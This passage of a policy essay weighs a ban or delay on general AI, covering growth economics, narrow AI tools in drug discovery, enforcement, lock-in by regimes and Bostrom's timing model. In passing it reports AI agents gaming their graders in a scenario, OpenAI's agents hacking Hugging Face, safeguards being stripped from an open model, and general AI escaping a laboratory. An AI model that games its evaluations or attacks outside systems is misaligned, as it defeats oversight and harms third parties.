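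Alexander's pessimism depends on three premises: that growth will fade without AI, that shrinking populations will make this worse, and that the risk of a catastrophe will stay high.

The first has good support. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the American economy had fallen by about 5 per cent a year since the 1930s. The economy kept growing because the country kept adding researchers. Their figures imply that each 1 per cent of progress makes the next 1 per cent about 3 per cent harder.

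If growth starts at 2 per cent a year and research effort never increases again, income per person after t years would be (1 + 3.1 × 0.02 × t)^(1/3.1) times today's level. Income would still grow, to about 1.6 times today's level after 50 years and 1.9 times after a century, compared with 2.7 and 7.2 times if growth stayed at 2 per cent. If narrow tools doubled what each researcher could achieve, the 50-year figure would rise from 1.6 to 1.9.

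The second premise matters more for a ban that lasts centuries. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. Some countries are already shrinking, but the world would not run short of potential researchers this century, especially since many poor countries could educate far more of them. Further ahead, if women had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be almost 30 per cent smaller than the one before, and after five generations births would have fallen by more than 80 per cent. The economist Charles Jones has shown that in a standard growth model, a population that shrinks forever eventually stops producing enough new ideas to raise living standards, so incomes level off but do not collapse.

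Alexander estimates the risks behind the third premise in *My AI Opinions* (2026). Over a 30-year pause, he gives a 5 per cent chance to each of three outcomes: people destroy themselves with biological weapons, they do so with nuclear weapons, or society declines into oblivion. He calls these "fake numbers", but they help show what the disagreement depends on. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 14 per cent over 30 years, or 40 per cent over a century at the same rate.

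Alexander still puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 20 per cent. If general AI would remove the other risks, then after about 43 years a permanent ban would become worse than building it immediately, judged on survival alone. A 30-year pause would have to cut the danger from AI from 20 per cent to just under 7 per cent to leave the overall chance of survival unchanged. He still thinks such a pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might also prevent lesser disasters such as dictatorship.

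These results depend on the background risk staying constant, and people can reduce it without general AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models could match top virologists on certain laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4 per cent. If those rates held for 30 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 9, 36 and 11 per cent respectively.

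An epidemic of that size would be terrible but would not end civilisation, so Alexander's 5 per cent for destruction looks high next to the experts' baseline. The experts' answers also suggest that much of the danger comes from AI that a ban might still allow. A society could remove most of that danger by checking who orders DNA, which doesn't require superintelligence. Growth would probably be slower without general AI, but the case for expecting ruin is much weaker.

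### What narrow tools could supply

Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people can get "(almost) everything" they want from AI without AGI. He says nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial physicist because its human physicists would do better work with better tools, and that the same is true of biologists and chemists. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

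Drug discovery offers some evidence. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI systems to choose a target in the body and design a molecule, rentosertib, for a fatal lung disease. In 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues published a small, short randomised trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

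Researchers have started using general language models in the field more recently. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse presented Robin, a group of AI agents that reads the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Robin suggested that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, might also treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug had a promising effect on cells in the laboratory. Robin did a wider range of the work than Insilico's systems, since it formed the hypothesis and interpreted the data, but people still carried out the experiments.

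Narrow systems have taken a new drug further than general systems in these two examples. But the narrow systems started earlier, and a drug takes years to reach patients, so the best discoveries of general systems may be still to come.

The trials themselves also limit how much general AI could add. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI had passed 80 to 90 per cent of first-stage trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's average. In second-stage trials, which test whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is roughly average. A more capable AI could design better molecules, but patients would still have to take them for months before anyone knew whether they worked. Aguirre's case is strongest in fields like this, where a narrow tool can speed up the mostly computational step and the slow step is physical, and weaker in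 fields where the slow step is thinking of a good question.

### Aguirre's "maybe" on managing the tools

Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage such powerful tools is "a clear…maybe". Each of his main worries would remain after a ban on AGI.

One danger is that a tool could give a malicious person the skills of a loyal team of chemists, which until now has been expensive and hard to recruit. Aguirre thinks better safeguards may prevent this as long as responsible companies control access, but he thinks governments would have to restrict which models anyone may publish. He also expects large-scale impersonation in scams and public debate, and suggests laws against AI that poses as a person and technical methods of tracing where a picture or text came from.

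Aguirre expects heavy job losses over a period of years even without AGI, and thinks some form of universal basic income or assets will probably be necessary. This is more pessimistic than the view that people would move into whatever tasks narrow tools can't do, partly because he would allow general systems of roughly human ability, which could replace many office workers.

He seems least confident about the problem of persuasion. Companies already use AI to keep people scrolling, and he expects them to generate content that is addictive to a specific person. He admits that governments have had many years to deal with the milder version on social media and have mostly failed. His best argument for going ahead anyway is that more powerful AI would hardly make any of this easier, unless people put the AI in charge and hoped for the best. In 2026 he restated the case in the Future of Life Institute's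 *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, adding that developers should be liable for harm and that people should limit what a system can access.

### The Foresight Institute's scenario for 2035

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers (August 2025), is an attempt to imagine such a society in more detail. It draws on interviews with experts and sets out two scenarios for the years up to 2035. In the Tool AI scenario, people scale up advanced, controllable systems that are often narrow and have little ability to act by themselves. These systems speed up science and other work but leave the judgement to people. In the other scenario, technology develops in a decentralised way with an emphasis on defence. The Foresight Institute presents both as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

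The Tool AI scenario requires that people choose tools over agents even when agents are available, that the tools deliver much of what people hope for from AGI, and that there is a way to share the gains. Its institutions include "capital dividend funds", which own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. People whose labour has lost value would then still have an income, though poverty remains a problem in the scenario.

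According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". This is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because the project chose whom to interview, and Aguirre was one of them. When a reader remarked on the "near term" qualification, a member of the project replied on the Foresight Institute's launch post that people saw Tool AI as a great solution "but mostly interim". The member said Tool AI would give society time to absorb the tools and prepare for AGI, which people could still build later. The same reader had run a small survey with a question about banning AI agents, worded to imply a permanent ban, and only one of 39 respondents voted for it.

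Foresight also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn key milestones in both scenarios into questions, which stay open until 2030. Even favourable forecasts would not make a whole scenario likely, because many things all have to happen. If a scenario needed five independent developments, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 17 per cent.

### Why a technical limit is more stable than a choice

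AI might also stay narrow because nobody manages to make it general. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a "Plateau" scenario in which companies run out of good training data and larger models bring little improvement. Agents lose track during long tasks and learn to trick the software that grades them. Investors withdraw, and by 2029 people treat AI as just another tool.

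Life on the plateau might closely resemble life under a ban, but the plateau would take much less effort to maintain. A technical limit applies equally to companies, criminals and foreign armies. Nobody would have to inspect data centres, and a state would gain nothing by breaking a promise not to build general AI, because it could not build it even in secret. In the two-player game between rival states, neither would have the option of building general AI.

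Time also affects a plateau and a ban differently. On a plateau, researchers can keep trying, and each expensive failure is further evidence that the limit is real. Under a ban, a decade without general AI shows only that people have obeyed the law or hidden their work well. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms make the forbidden project cheaper. People under a ban would also know, or strongly suspect, that general AI was possible, so anyone considering breaking it would have reason to think the attempt could succeed.

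But a plateau can end without anyone deciding to end it. In one of CFG's two endings, a leading company gambles on a huge training run in 2027, and it succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by December a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments rush to pass laws. A plateau is more stable than a ban while the limit lasts, but a society that relies on the plateau has less protection when it ends, because it lacks the inspectors and rules that a society with a ban would already have.

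A society could remain without general AI because progress stalls or because it decides against building it. A stall no longer looks like the likelier of the two. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test their policies, includes two futures in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. But it also cites METR's estimate of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete about half the time, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Progress could still stall, but a society that wants to avoid general AI would be unwise to count on it. It would probably have to decide against general AI and keep enforcing that decision.

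### Who would own the tools and enforce the ban

A ban could make the AI industry less concentrated. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, while many less advanced abilities become cheap and widely available. If the ban removed the most advanced AI, many firms could supply much of what remained.

Licensing could undo this, because if every developer needed a charter, small companies might not be able to afford the lawyers that large ones could. CFG's scenario "Big AI" describes a related danger, in which the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few companies end up controlling the AI that people use every day.

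Aguirre thinks that publishing powerful models openly makes them less safe, and he doubts that it would do much to spread control over them. Free operating systems have existed for decades, but Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate. He would prefer AI developed by governments or nonprofits, and assistants with a legal duty to serve their users, as a lawyer must serve a client. He also suggests that companies pay the people whose data they train on.

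Public ownership has attracted wider interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, large AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed support for sharing the gains broadly, and possible methods include a public fund that invests in AI. Senator Sanders's bill for an American AI Wealth Fund cites Alaska, which has paid its residents dividends from oil revenue for decades. Alaska's payment fell 60 per cent, from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Families could hardly rely on such a dividend as their main income. It also wouldn't give them control over the tools unless they could influence how the fund voted its shares.

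Whoever enforces the ban would hold a different kind of power. The authority would know where the large data centres are and what they are running, and could close a company by refusing a licence. It might also be tempted to exempt itself, for example by taking a general system from a private laboratory and keeping it for the government's own intelligence service. A ban therefore has to apply to the state's own laboratories, and someone outside the government has to be able to inspect them. Inspectors from a rival country might be the most reliable, since they would have a strong motive to find violations.

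### Whether narrow tools could entrench a regime

A government that wanted to stay in power could make good use of tools that the ban allows. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Facial recognition is one of the narrowest kinds of AI, so repression does not require general AI.

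Making a regime last for centuries is much harder. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask what could make a set of values or an institution last for millions of years. Regimes usually change because leaders die, successors want something else, officials stop believing, or the population rebels. General AI could remove each of these causes. A ruler could store their aims in a system that never ages and keep identical copies to detect and repair any change. Other general systems could do all the work of the state, including policing and defence, so the regime would not need anyone's loyalty. If no outside power could defeat it, it might last almost indefinitely.

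Narrow tools lack most of these abilities. A camera network can find a dissident but can't decide whether a new policy is faithful to what the founder wanted. People have to make such judgements, and those people eventually die and leave the decisions to others. Forecasting software might warn of a coup, but officials would have to be willing to act on the warning, and they might be the ones planning the coup.

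Suppose a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of falling each year, and narrow surveillance reduces this to 1 per cent. Its chance of lasting 50 years rises from 13 to 61 per cent. Fifty years of dictatorship would be a disaster for two generations, but the chance of it lasting 500 years is still below 1 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the dictatorship would have to keep its annual risk of falling below 0.07 per cent.

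Finnveden and his co-authors show that general AI would make lasting lock-in feasible, but this doesn't quite prove that nothing else could. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 and passed it on twice, relying mostly on informers and prison camps. A large set of narrow tools that came close to patchwork AGI might also replace enough officials to help a regime last. Still, their argument is a good reason to think that a ban on general AI would protect against the most permanent kind of tyranny, even if it did little to prevent ordinary tyranny.

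### A delay or a permanent state

Many people who want to hold back general AI, including Aguirre, see holding it back as a delay. Even Altman now accepts some slowing down. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he told Axios he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). But releasing models more slowly is very different from withholding them.

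In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to wait before building superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would drop to 33 per cent.

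That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time. This makes waiting worthwhile, but during each year of delay, people die who might have been saved. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety improves very fast, because people don't need to wait long, and also when safety hardly improves, because they gain little by waiting.

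His analysis counts only people already alive. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival would ignore ordinary deaths and compare the danger from AI with other threats to the species. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that does this. The table applies both approaches to an invented case in which building superintelligence today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. In the last column, other threats have a 0.5 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, close to Alexander's estimate, and a successful superintelligence removes them.

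| Yearly fall in the danger from AI | Danger at which people alive today should stop waiting | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | None | About 40 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 9 years | 23 years |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 4 years | 6 years |

In the second row, once the danger is down to 19 per cent, another year of safety research would reduce it by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people would die, and a successful launch would have saved about four fifths of them, which is also about 2 per cent of people. Waiting any longer would do the living more harm than good. A year's delay does much less harm to humanity's chances of survival, so for that goal it is better to wait until the danger is far lower.

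In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving future generations out of the model, and points out that Bostrom's own earlier work did much to make people care about them. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to a thousand. Above all, he thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

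Bostrom had already accepted part of this in a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that an overall judgement would also have to consider other important factors. The demand for consent is harder for him to answer. It also applies to a permanent ban, which would decide for billions of people. Some of them might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured, though the survivors would be free to reconsider the ban.

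Both approaches in the table favor a delay over a permanent ban, as long as safety research keeps making progress. Bostrom finds that never building superintelligence is best only if the danger is extremely high and research does almost nothing to reduce it. A total ban could slow that research, because some of it requires studying advanced models. In many cases, Bostrom therefore prefers developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. This would mean keeping general AI in a laboratory, from which it could escape or be stolen.

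Alexander would instead have the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and slow down training, so that researchers could thoroughly test each generation of AI before the next. He thinks a good agreement could gain 20 to 50 years, and that people could end it early if the research went well. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because small groups outside the agreement would eventually be able to overtake the countries in it.

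All the delays in the table fall within the half-century for which Heninger finds historical precedents. He has much less evidence about longer periods. He argues that a ban could last a thousand years only if each generation convinced the next that it was worth keeping, which policing could not do.
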